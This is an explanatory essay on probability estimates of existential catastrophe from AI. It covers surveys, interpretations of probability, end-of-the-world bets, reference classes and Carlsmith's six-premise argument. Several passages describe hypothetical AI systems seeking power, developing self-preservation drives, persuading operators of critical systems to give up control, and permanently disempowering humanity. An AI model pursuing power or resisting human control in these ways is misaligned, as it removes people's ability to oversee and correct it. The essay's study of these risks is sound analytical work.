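# Probability estimates of existential risk from AI: why they are hard to justify, and how politics moves them

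## What P(doom) is and what numbers people give

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. Both people who build AI systems and people who want to stop AI development quote such figures, often in the form "there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone". In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) at Anthropic, set off a public argument by giving a figure of more than 10% for the coming decade.

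When a weather service gives a 10% chance of rain, it can point to a long public record showing that it rained on about one in ten past days with similar readings. No such record exists for human extinction, so it is fair to ask what a 10% estimate of extinction from AI is based on. It might be a worked-out argument, a rough average of what the speaker's colleagues say, or a feeling of unease that the speaker has turned into a figure, and a listener can't tell which from the number alone.

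### The term

"Doom" is a loose term for outcomes that other writers define more carefully. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, as with the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe. They call a risk existential if humanity could never recover its full potential, which includes extinction but also, for instance, a permanent totalitarian regime. P(doom) normally refers to existential risk, though people who use the term seldom specify this.

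The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write "p(doom)", in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI. He wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suggested that doom sells. The term remained in-group shorthand until 2023, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 and well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public about AI. Interviewers then started asking people for their p(doom).

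### What people answer

Individual estimates cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability at 99%, and Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, who puts it at effectively zero. Several researchers have also polled groups, whose answers are easier to compare.

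*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with subject experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. In 2023 Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risks, polled attendees, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The newest expert figures come from a standing panel, which the institute reports on in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

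| Group | Date | Outcome | Time horizon | Median (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | June–October 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, same tournament | June–October 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | by 2100 | about 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, Grace and colleagues | autumn 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, caused by AI | none given | 5% (16.2%) |
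| 655 other AI researchers, same survey | autumn 2023 | The same | within 100 years | 5% (14.4%) |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no cause named | before 2100 | 25% (34%) |
| AI experts, Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

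The rows do not measure the same event, so the last column is not a simple ranking of how worried each group is, though it probably reflects some difference, with superforecasters the least worried and safety leaders the most. For example, if AI caused a war that killed a billion people and the survivors then rebuilt, that would count in the bottom row and in none of the others. If everyone lived on in comfort under machines that no human could overrule, that would count as disempowerment for the researchers and safety leaders, on most readings of the word, but would not count for the superforecasters.

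The 2026 safety leaders also answered a question that did not mention AI, so a nuclear war could count. One respondent thought outright extinction would be hard to bring about and mostly had such indirect routes in mind. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. A third would not call an outcome disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on events. Respondents at the same meeting therefore interpreted the same question differently. Most had also decided beforehand that such risks were worth devoting their careers to, so the 25% figure is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general think.

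In the 2023 survey, the median answer was 5%, but a minority of researchers with very high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2%. Relatively few researchers gave answers close to either figure. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

Other studies use words like "catastrophic" for outcomes far less severe than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 out of 24 AI risks a better than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses that large. These figures are therefore not comparable to estimates of extinction risk.

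One person can give different probabilities for different bad outcomes. In April 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated about a 20% chance of an AI takeover and about a 50% chance that humanity will have somehow irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. A newspaper could report either figure as his P(doom).

### The basic tools

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone on the way to work who is fairly sure they locked the front door might have a credence of 0.9 that it is locked. The 0.9 describes the person's knowledge, since the door is either locked or unlocked. P(doom) is a credence, so it depends on whose knowledge went into it. In 2024, for example, Geoffrey Hinton gave more than 50% as his independent impression and 10–20% as his view with everything considered.

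*Conditional probability*, written P(A|B), is the probability of A assuming that B is true. Suppose a commuter has a 55% chance of missing the train if the bus is late and a 5% chance if it is on time, and the bus is late one day in ten. The overall chance of missing the train is then 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5% = 10%. Another commuter who accepts both conditional figures but thinks the bus is late more often would get a higher total.

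Much disagreement about AI risk could come from different views of which future is likely. The expert panel of 2026 gave a 2% chance of a mass-death catastrophe if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose two people accept both figures and consider no other pace of progress. If one thinks rapid progress is as likely as slow, their P(doom) is 6%. If the other gives rapid progress a one in eight chance, theirs is 3%. One estimate is double the other, even though they agree on how dangerous each future would be. For this reason, a reader who replied to *Stop talking about p(doom)* proposed splitting the number into P(AGI) and P(doom|AGI), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can.

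*Bayes' rule* gives the new credence a person should hold after learning something. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E it reads:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / [P(E|H) × P(H) + P(E|not H) × P(not H)]

Suppose your credence that a neighbour has gone on holiday is 10%, and then you notice that their car is gone. The probability of the car being gone is 90% if they are on holiday and, say, 30% if they aren't, because people drive to the shops. Bayes' rule gives a new credence of 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 25%. Your credence rises because the car is three times as likely to be gone if the neighbour is on holiday as if they aren't. If it were equally likely either way, your credence should stay at 10%. The calculation also needs the initial 10%, which the rule doesn't provide.

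*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on about seventy of them, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. A single rainy day is almost no evidence of calibration, because rain is consistent with both a 70% forecast and a 40% forecast.

Finally, a probability can express *randomness* or *ignorance*. You would give a 50% chance of heads to the next toss of a coin you know to be fair, and also to one that somebody has bent in a way you cannot see. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, you should stay at 50% for the fair coin but move a long way towards heads for the bent one. A P(doom) mostly expresses ignorance about how AI systems will work and what people will do with them, so we should expect it to change as people learn more. But it is hard to tell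 whether an estimate changed because people learned something or for another reason.

### Four complaints

Critics of P(doom) tend to conflate four complaints: that the number is meaningless, unjustified, unstable and unfit for policy. A defender can answer one without answering the other three.

The objection that p(doom) is meaningless has a mild and a severe form. The mild one, which Isaac King (2024) makes in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, is that the term is ambiguous. It might refer to AI killing us within 5–10 years or within 80–200 years, or to our dying soon after AGI arrives, assuming that it does, and these could have wildly different probabilities. A speaker can fix this by naming the event, the date and the assumptions. The severe objection is that even then, no fact would make the number right or wrong. Something like it may lie behind the word "pseudo-scientific" in The Spectator's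 *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries*. The usual reply is that a person's credence shows in the odds at which they would bet, but *How to define p(doom) and why it matters* concedes that betting does not work for an apocalypse, because nobody would be around to collect.

A number can have a clear meaning but no good grounds, as when a man tells you that a jar in a shop he has never visited holds 412 sweets. Grace and colleagues acknowledge much of this problem in their own survey. They know of no unusual forecasting skill among their respondents, who are experts in AI, and they note that experts in other fields have forecast poorly. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* goes further and blames the framing of the question.

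In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, the answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that its users can always switch off, while the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. The least worried experts also knew the least about the ideas of AI safety research, which Field takes as a reason to teach those ideas. But people could equally have read about the danger because they already believed in it, and the survey cannot settle which explanation is right, since only about a tenth of those invited took part. Either way, the experts seem to disagree about what kind of thing AI will be, and it isn't obvious that any amount of present-day data could resolve that disagreement.

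An estimate can change quickly for good reason, as the credence about the neighbour did when it went from 10% to 25%. Instability is a problem when a number moves although nothing relevant has come to light. An estimate can also stay the same when something relevant has. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which the researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but their median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe stayed at 5%. Their judgment may be settled, or their answer may have little to do with the technology.

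Kauk's experiment suggests that estimates can agree closely without being well founded. He put the 2023 survey question to 241 large language models. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, which is far closer agreement than among human researchers. But 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks the figure is unlikely to be an independent judgment. It is more plausibly an average of what people have written.

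Even with a clear, well-grounded and steady figure, a government might not know what to do. A minister choosing between measures needs to know how much each would lower the risk, and a single total doesn't show that. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* did answer a question closer to this one, and the number of risks they placed above the 10% line fell from 18 to five when they assumed practical safeguards were in place. Scientific American also reports the objection that talk of speculative futures draws attention away from harms AI already does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, which would still apply if the 10% were proved correct.

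The best case for keeping the number is that even a rough estimate could be useful to a government, which only needs to tell one in ten from one in a million, not 8% from 12%. The same reader who wanted to split P(doom) in two recalled that many people once dismissed arguments about the far future as mathematical blackmail, because large enough stakes can make even a tiny probability seem to justify any sacrifice. The debate changed when people claimed that the probability is not tiny. Every median in the table is above one in three hundred, which would be enough if the answers did not depend too much on how the question was worded.

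## What a probability can mean for an event that happens at most once

Whether any fact could make a P(doom) right or wrong depends on what a probability is. Philosophers have mostly given three answers: a frequency, meaning how often something happens in a long series of cases; a propensity, meaning a physical tendency of a set-up to produce a result; or a degree of belief. For dice, the three usually give the same number, because people can throw a die thousands of times and count the results. Human extinction can happen only once and hasn't happened yet, so there is no such count for it.

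### Frequencies and propensities

On the simplest frequency view, the probability of an outcome is the share of actual cases in which it occurs. If 30 of a town's last 100 winters were snowy, the probability of a snowy winter there is 30%. This view works badly when there are few cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that under it, a coin tossed exactly once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, however lopsided the coin is, and a coin that is never tossed has no probability of heads at all.

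If humanity develops superhuman AI only once, the frequency of extinction from AI will be either 0 or 1, so an estimate of 10%, read as a frequency, will be wrong in both cases. You could count something else, such as past technologies or the extinctions of other species, but you would first have to decide which of them AI resembles.

The mathematician Richard von Mises defined probability as the frequency that an outcome would approach in a series of trials that went on forever. To apply this definition to AI, we would have to imagine endless copies of the Earth going through this century. We can't observe those copies, and it isn't clear that there is any fact about what fraction of them would survive. We would also have to say what the copies have in common, such as whether they all have the same AI companies or the same laws.

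Von Mises accepted that the phrase "probability of death" means nothing when applied to one person, however much we know about their health. Anyone who agrees with him should call P(doom) meaningless too. But they should also object when a surgeon tells a patient that an operation carries a 5% risk of death, and few people would.

The philosopher Karl Popper developed the propensity view partly to make sense of single cases in physics, such as the claim that a particular radium atom has a probability of 1/2 of decaying within 1,600 years. The propensity belongs to the atom's physical situation, whatever anyone believes about it. Some versions of the theory apply only to situations that can recur, which brings back the problem that a one-time event leaves nothing to count. Others, including Popper's later version, allow a propensity on a single occasion. Under these versions, the present world,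 with its AI companies, chip factories and governments, might have a real tendency of a certain strength to end in catastrophe.

Even if the world does have some tendency to produce an AI catastrophe, nobody knows how to measure it. Physicists can learn about one radium atom by observing many others, but we have no other Earths to observe. The philosopher Donald Gillies objects that claims about such single-case propensities are untestable. The tendency would presumably also change whenever a government passed a law or a company made a discovery.

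Someone who believes in propensities can still give a P(doom), but it will be an estimate of the propensity. Suppose they think the world's real chance of catastrophe is either 2% or 18%, and have no idea which. Their P(doom) should be the average, 10%. This number is a credence, since they are sure that the real chance isn't 10%.

### Credences as betting rates

In the 1920s and 1930s, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently worked out how to use prices to attach numbers to beliefs. *La prévision* (de Finetti 1937) sets out de Finetti's version at length. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. If you would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at 30 cents, your credence in rain is 30%. This definition doesn't require the event to be repeatable, so it works as well for a single election as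 for a coin toss.

Ramsey and de Finetti then argued that a rational person's prices must be consistent with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who has a credence of 0.51 in both a claim and its denial. They will pay 51 cents for a ticket on each, or $1.02 in all. Exactly one of the tickets will pay $1, so they lose two cents whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*.

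A person could make a less obvious mistake of this kind with P(doom). Suppose someone gives 5% to AI causing human extinction, 10% to AI permanently disempowering people who survive, and 12% to one or the other happening. Suppose also, for now, that they could collect on bets about these outcomes, with each winning ticket worth $1. A bookmaker sells them a ticket on extinction for 5 cents and a ticket on disempowerment for 10 cents, then pays them 12 cents for a ticket that covers either outcome. The bookmaker keeps 3 cents whatever happens. If neither disaster occurs, no ticket pays, and if one does, the bookmaker pays out $1 on that ticket and collects $1 on the combined ticket. To avoid the loss, the person must give the combined outcome 15%, the sum of the other two estimates.

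Mathematicians have proved that anyone whose credences break the rules of probability is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and that anyone whose credences obey the rules is safe from one. The argument is mainly about consistency rather than betting. Ramsey thought it absurd that an inconsistent person's choices would depend on how the options happened to be described.

The argument gives people a reason to make their credences consistent with one another, but not to choose 1% over 20%. A bookmaker can't guarantee a profit from someone who gives extinction 1% and survival 99%, or from someone who gives them 20% and 80%. Adding Bayes' rule doesn't settle the matter, because the rule needs a starting credence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person could satisfy all these requirements and still be certain that the sentence you are now reading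 rules the universe.

Ramsey also wanted credences to match frequencies. In his example, a man concludes that a toadstool is unwholesome whenever he sees that it is yellow, and his credence should match the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. For extinction from AI, there is no comparable set of cases from which to work out a proportion.

Other philosophers hold that evidence supports a claim to some definite degree regardless of what anyone believes. The clues in a murder case, for example, may strongly support the butler's guilt even if everyone suspects the cook. If so, 1% and 20% can't both be the right response to the same evidence about AI. But Timothy Williamson, who defends a view of this kind, rejects the demand for a procedure to calculate the figure. So there may be a correct P(doom) given what we now know, even if no one can work it out.

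### Betting on the end of the world

During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Such a bet is worth nothing to the person who places it, because nobody would be alive to collect. For the same reason, you should be happy to sell, for one cent, a ticket that pays $1 if everybody dies, however sure you are that they will. If we inferred people's credences from the prices they would accept for these tickets, everyone's P(doom) would be about zero, including that of Roman Yampolskiy, who puts his at 99%.

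One way to keep the betting definition of probability is to ask what price you would regard as fair, whether or not you would trade at it. But you can only name a fair price by consulting your credence, which the price was supposed to measure.

Another way out is for the sceptic to pay first. The economist Garett Jones called this an "uninsurance policy" on Econlib (2012). The pessimist gets money now and repays a larger sum only if things turn out fine. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet in January 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for many years. Under the terms given in Caplan (2017), Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth. The bet therefore concerns extinction,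 and Caplan would win even if humans had survived but permanently lost control to machines.

We can work out the probability at which this bet is fair. Let *p* be the probability that the world ends in the way the bet describes, and let *r* be the yearly real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, at which both men would exchange money now for money later if they were sure of surviving. The bet runs for about 13 years. It is fair when $100 today equals the present value of the $200, multiplied by the probability that Yudkowsky has to pay it:

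100 = (1 − p) × 200 / (1 + r)^13

which gives

p = 1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2

At a real interest rate of 2%, the promise of $200 in 2030 is worth about $155 in 2017. Yudkowsky expects to come out ahead if he thinks the chance that he will have to pay is below 65%, so the break-even probability of doom is 35%. Other interest rates give very different break-even probabilities.

| Real interest rate | Break-even probability of doom before 2030 |
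|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

Even if everyone agreed on 2% and the money was all that mattered, we could conclude only that Yudkowsky's P(doom) was above 35% and Caplan's was below it.

A later bet shows how wide the gap can be. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) explains that he gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. In return, Colbourn promised him €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if Colbourn or his heirs were still alive at the end of 2027. With the 5% real return that Grilo expected on his investments, the bet breaks even at a 40% chance that Colbourn never has to pay. Colbourn thought that chance was about 50%, while Grilo put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year. Their credences differed by a factor of more than a million, yet the same terms would have suited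 a sceptic at 35% and a pessimist at 45%.

The interest rate causes a deeper problem than not knowing which row of the table to use. Caplan describes his bet as primarily a wager that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could double his $100 without Yudkowsky's help. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan. Suppose a bank had offered Yudkowsky $100 at a real rate of 3%. He would owe the bank about $147 in 2030 if the world survived, and the debt wouldn't matter if it didn't. That is better than owing Caplan $200, whatever the probability of doom. So someone who can borrow at a low rate has no financial reason to take the bet, and if they take it anyway, we learn little about their P(doom). Colbourn, who faced the same criticism, answered that he couldn't get a bank loan because he had no stable income, and that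 loans against his cryptocurrency cost around 10%.

Market interest rates may also already reflect some fear of extinction. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish start from a standard equation, r = ρ + σg, where r is the real interest rate, ρ measures how heavily people discount the future (partly because they might be dead), g is economic growth, and σ is how much people want to even out their spending over time. People save less if they expect to die soon or to be rich soon, and less saving makes loans scarce and pushes rates up. A high rate could therefore mean that investors expect either extinction or abundance. With ordinary values for the other terms, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% a year would raise the real rate from 3% to 31%. Real rates on ten-year and thirty-year US government bonds were both only 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors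 didn't expect either outcome soon, or that the market was badly wrong.

The calculation also assumes that, apart from interest, a dollar now is about as useful as a dollar later in a world that survives. Colbourn thought that a euro for PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than two euros in 2028. On that valuation, he should have taken the bet even if he had been certain that humanity would survive. But a pessimist who has to lock up the repayment as security can't spend the money from the bet without finding the same amount elsewhere, so the bet may be useless to them even at a P(doom) of 90%.

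The pessimist also might not pay. If Caplan thought there was a 20% chance of this in a world that survived, his break-even probability at a 2% interest rate would fall from 35% to 19%. Jones suggested that a pessimist might have to promise $2 for each $1 received if he could offer collateral, and $4 if he couldn't. The risk also depends on the pessimist's belief, since someone who grows more certain of doom has less reason to save for the repayment.

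Finally, people bet for reasons other than money. Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan had never lost a public bet. Yudkowsky joked that he was exploiting Caplan's record to keep the world in existence, and said that the bet did not necessarily express a strong view about the probability. Colbourn said he bet mainly to show publicly how seriously he took the danger. The bets are good evidence that both pessimists were worried, but I doubt we can infer from them whether a person's P(doom) is 20% or 60%.

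### Are these probabilities meaningless?

The argument that P(doom) is meaningless can now be put in four premises:

1. A probability has meaning only if some possible observation would count for or against it.
2. Nobody can count how often AI causes human extinction, because it happens at most once.
3. Nobody can properly bet on it, because a person who bet on extinction could never collect.
4. The outcome won't help. Survival is consistent with a risk of 1% and with a risk of 90%, and after extinction nobody will be left to check.

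It would follow that "there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" has no meaning.

The claim about counting is true. The claim about betting is nearly true, since a bet is possible if the pessimist is paid first, but it yields only an imprecise probability. The claim about the outcome is too strong. If one person gave extinction by 2100 a probability of 90% and another gave it 1%, survival would be about ten times as likely on the optimist's view as on the pessimist's, so by Bayes' rule survival would be substantial evidence for the optimist. It would hardly help us choose between 1% and 20%, because those estimates give survival probabilities of 99% and 80%.

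The argument fails at its opening premise. A historian might be 80% confident that a medieval king was murdered, even though the evidence that could confirm it has been lost for centuries and no new observation will ever bear on it. We understand what the historian means, and we can ask what the confidence is based on. Likewise, someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction from AI is reporting a credence, and we know what it would be like to hold a higher or lower one. The number therefore means something, but the argument does show that such a credence is extremely hard to check, which is a good reason to doubt that it is justified.

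### What people's choices reveal

Someone might accept this and still refuse to name a number because they think any figure would be made up. The best reply draws on Ramsey's observation that every decision is in a sense a bet. When you run for a train, you are betting that it hasn't left. Likewise, a person who has to act on AI risk will act as though the danger is above or below some level, even if they never put a number on it.

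Suppose a parliament votes on a law requiring safety tests for powerful AI systems, and its members agree that the law is worth passing only if the risk of extinction is above one in a thousand. They are treating the risk as higher than that if they pass the law, and as lower if they reject it. They still face this choice if they declare the probability unknowable, because failing to pass the law has the same effect as rejecting it.

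But a vote shows only whether the members put the risk above or below a threshold. Suppose they pass the testing law but reject a complete ban on training such systems, which they agree would be justified only if the risk were above 30%. We can infer that they put the risk between 0.1% and 30%, but not whether they put it at 1% or 20%. More votes with different thresholds could narrow the range, but parliaments don't vote on a finely graded series of AI laws, and in practice the members would not agree on the thresholds.

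That disagreement matters because a choice depends on what people want as well as on what they believe. In 2026 Caplan made a second bet of the same kind, paying $250 for a promise of $500 after inflation at the start of 2030. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) says he has never met a believer in AI doom who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, as he thinks they would if they took their view seriously. He has a point against anyone who says that doom is nearly certain and close. The point is much weaker against someone who puts it at 40%, because by their own estimate they have a 60% chance of living on with the debts. They may also think it wrong to take on debts they would struggle to repay, or not want a more luxurious life, so their failure to borrow is consistent with a wide range of credences.

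One person's probability may also be a range. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if an ordinary event happens, such as a particular candidate winning an election. Someone might be willing to buy it for up to 5 cents and to sell it for more than 15 cents, but refuse to trade at prices in between. De Finetti's definition assumes a single price at which they would do either. If no such price exists, their credence is imprecise, and offering them more bets won't turn it into one number.

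## Why past cases and step-by-step models do not fix the number

A sceptic can ask anyone who gives a P(doom), as a number or a range, where it came from. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three ways to answer. A forecaster can point to past cases, as a car insurer does when it sets a premium from the accidents of similar drivers. They can reason from a theory of how the event would come about, as Sherlock Holmes does in one story when he gives an exact probability of catching a thief because he has worked out that the thief is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel. Or the forecaster can give a figure based on their own judgment, without showing how they reached it.

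Narayanan and Kapoor don't think judgment is a separate source of support for an estimate. We trust an experienced doctor who senses that a patient is seriously ill before she can say why, because she has seen thousands of patients. A hunch with no past cases or sound theory behind it is only a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament and found the kind of speculation anyone might engage in. Forecasters suggested that an AI might talk the operators of critical systems into giving up control, cool the planet so that its computers run faster, or look for resources in space and leave us alone. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good record on other questions makes a forecaster more credible on this one.

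People who know little about a question also tend to avoid very small numbers. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the probability of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that there won't be one, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's answer is about 700 times too high.

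Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, when they reissued their essay in October 2026, that estimates of existential risk from AI were no more rigorous than in 2024. If they are right about judgment, support for a P(doom) has to come from past cases or theory.

### Which past cases?

A *reference class* is the set of past cases whose frequency we use to estimate the probability of a new case. Every case belongs to many such sets, and they can give different probabilities. The Victorian logician John Venn asked readers to suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with consumption. John Smith is an Englishman with consumption. His chance of benefiting is 10% if we count him among the English and 90% if we count him among the consumptives. Figures for consumptive Englishmen would help, but Smith also has a particular age and job, and a class that matched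 him in every respect would contain nobody else.

This is the *reference class problem*. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that every account of probability faces it, not only the view that probabilities are frequencies. Someone who thinks probabilities are propensities, or physical tendencies, has to say which features of the world make up the set-up that has the tendency. Someone who thinks evidence supports a claim to a definite degree has to say which evidence to include. Someone who asks only that their credences be consistent escapes the problem, but their numbers then give them no guidance about what to expect. Once they want their credences to fit the facts, the problem comes back. The man in Ramsey's example, who judged a toadstool by the record of yellow ones, could equally have counted all the toadstools in that wood, or only the large yellow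 ones.

Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, similarly argues that a doctor who calls a patient's risk a credence still has to decide which facts about the patient should determine it. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistical methods can keep the reference class problem small overall for someone who makes many predictions at once. Those methods can't solve it for any one individual, though, and P(doom) is also a prediction about one case.

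Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no forecast has a uniquely correct reference class, but they think this is a bigger problem for some forecasts than for others. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which records it uses, which the insurer can tolerate. When forecasters considered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, they could learn something from failed negotiations, countries that had left international agreements, or forced changes of currency, though none of these was a close match.

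For AI, people have proposed the extinction of other species, transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Some rough arithmetic shows how far apart the answers can be:

- A mammal species typically lasts about a million years, which suggests a risk of about 0.01% per century.
- If AI is the third great economic transformation, after farming and industry, then humanity has survived both of the earlier ones. A rule of thumb due to the mathematician Laplace gives an event that has not occurred in *n* trials a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) on the next trial. With two trials, that is 25%.
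- If we count a thousand deadly industrial accidents, none of which ended humanity, the same rule gives about 0.1% for the next one.

The highest of these figures is 2,500 times the lowest. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we cannot use any of the three classes to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and that most of the uncertainty is about those two questions.

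Other people compare the arrival of AI with the arrival of humans, who gained control over what happens to chimpanzees. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) finds this comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people make many choices about how to build AI.

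We could also estimate the risk from how often past warnings of doom came true. In 2025 Liam Robins, a mathematics student, lowered his P(doom) partly because earlier predictions of doom had all failed. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, now thinks those predictions were the wrong comparison, because cranks and religious zealots made most of them. He would count only cases in which leading experts warned that inventions in their own field might cause human extinction, and apart from AI he can think of just one, nuclear weapons. That case resembles AI more closely, but one case is too few to give a useful frequency.

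The record of human survival has another weakness as evidence. In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, an episode of the interview programme Doom Debates, the host, Shapira, asks Robins to compare a world in which humanity dies out in 2027 with one in which it doesn't. In 2025, people in both worlds would look back on an unbroken record of survival, so the record does not help us tell which world we are in. We might still learn something about the sort of people who raise alarms from a long list of false ones.

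### Why asteroids are different

No asteroid large enough to threaten civilisation has struck in recorded history, but scientists can still estimate how likely such an impact is. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and they know how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises. Suppose, for simplicity, that impacts of a certain size happen once a century and that impacts with ten times the energy happen a tenth as often. An impact with 10,000 times the energy should then happen about once in a million years. Scientists can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to destroy agriculture worldwide.

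A clear trend in past data is not enough to fix a probability, as titotal shows with terrorism. Researchers catalogued more than 13,000 attacks from a 50-year period and found a regular relationship between the number of deaths in an attack and how rare such attacks are. Extending that trend line to the whole human population gives a probability of 3 in a billion that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this number very seriously. The data cover a thousandfold range of deaths, and the line would have to hold over a further ten-millionfold range. A very slight downward bend would make the probability at least a thousand times smaller. The slope also changed considerably within the 50 years of data.

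The physical laws that govern asteroids stay the same, but terrorists acquire new weapons and governments respond to them. AI is much more like terrorism in this respect. It has caused too few deaths to establish any trend, and a trend for today's systems might not apply to the systems that people fear. Even for asteroids, we can use the data to estimate only how often a large one will be on course to hit the Earth. We have no comparable data on whether people would manage to deflect it.

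Several forecasters have tried to supply a theory for AI by estimating how much computing power AGI would need, assuming that it must perform about as many computations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find such assumptions far shakier than the ones behind the asteroid estimate. Even if the assumptions were correct, they would only help predict when AGI might arrive, not whether anyone could control it.

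### Carlsmith's six premises

A forecaster who has no theory can still break the catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each one. Carlsmith does this for one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems take power from humans by 2070. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make plans and understand how power would help them carry those plans out.

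Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. The probability that all six are true is then

P(1) × P(2|1) × P(3|1, 2) × … × P(6|1 to 5).

The table gives Carlsmith's figures, then shows the result of lowering or raising the first five by ten percentage points and the last by four. The last changes less because it has little room to rise.

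| Premise | Carlsmith | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
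| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 91% | 99% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.7%** | **12.5%** |

It is hard to imagine what evidence could justify 40% for the third premise rather than 30% or 50%. Yet changes of this size, all in the same direction, make the highest final probability about seven times the lowest. Errors in different directions would partly cancel. But someone who is generally gloomy about AI will probably give high answers to all six questions, and multiplying those answers compounds the effect of their gloom.

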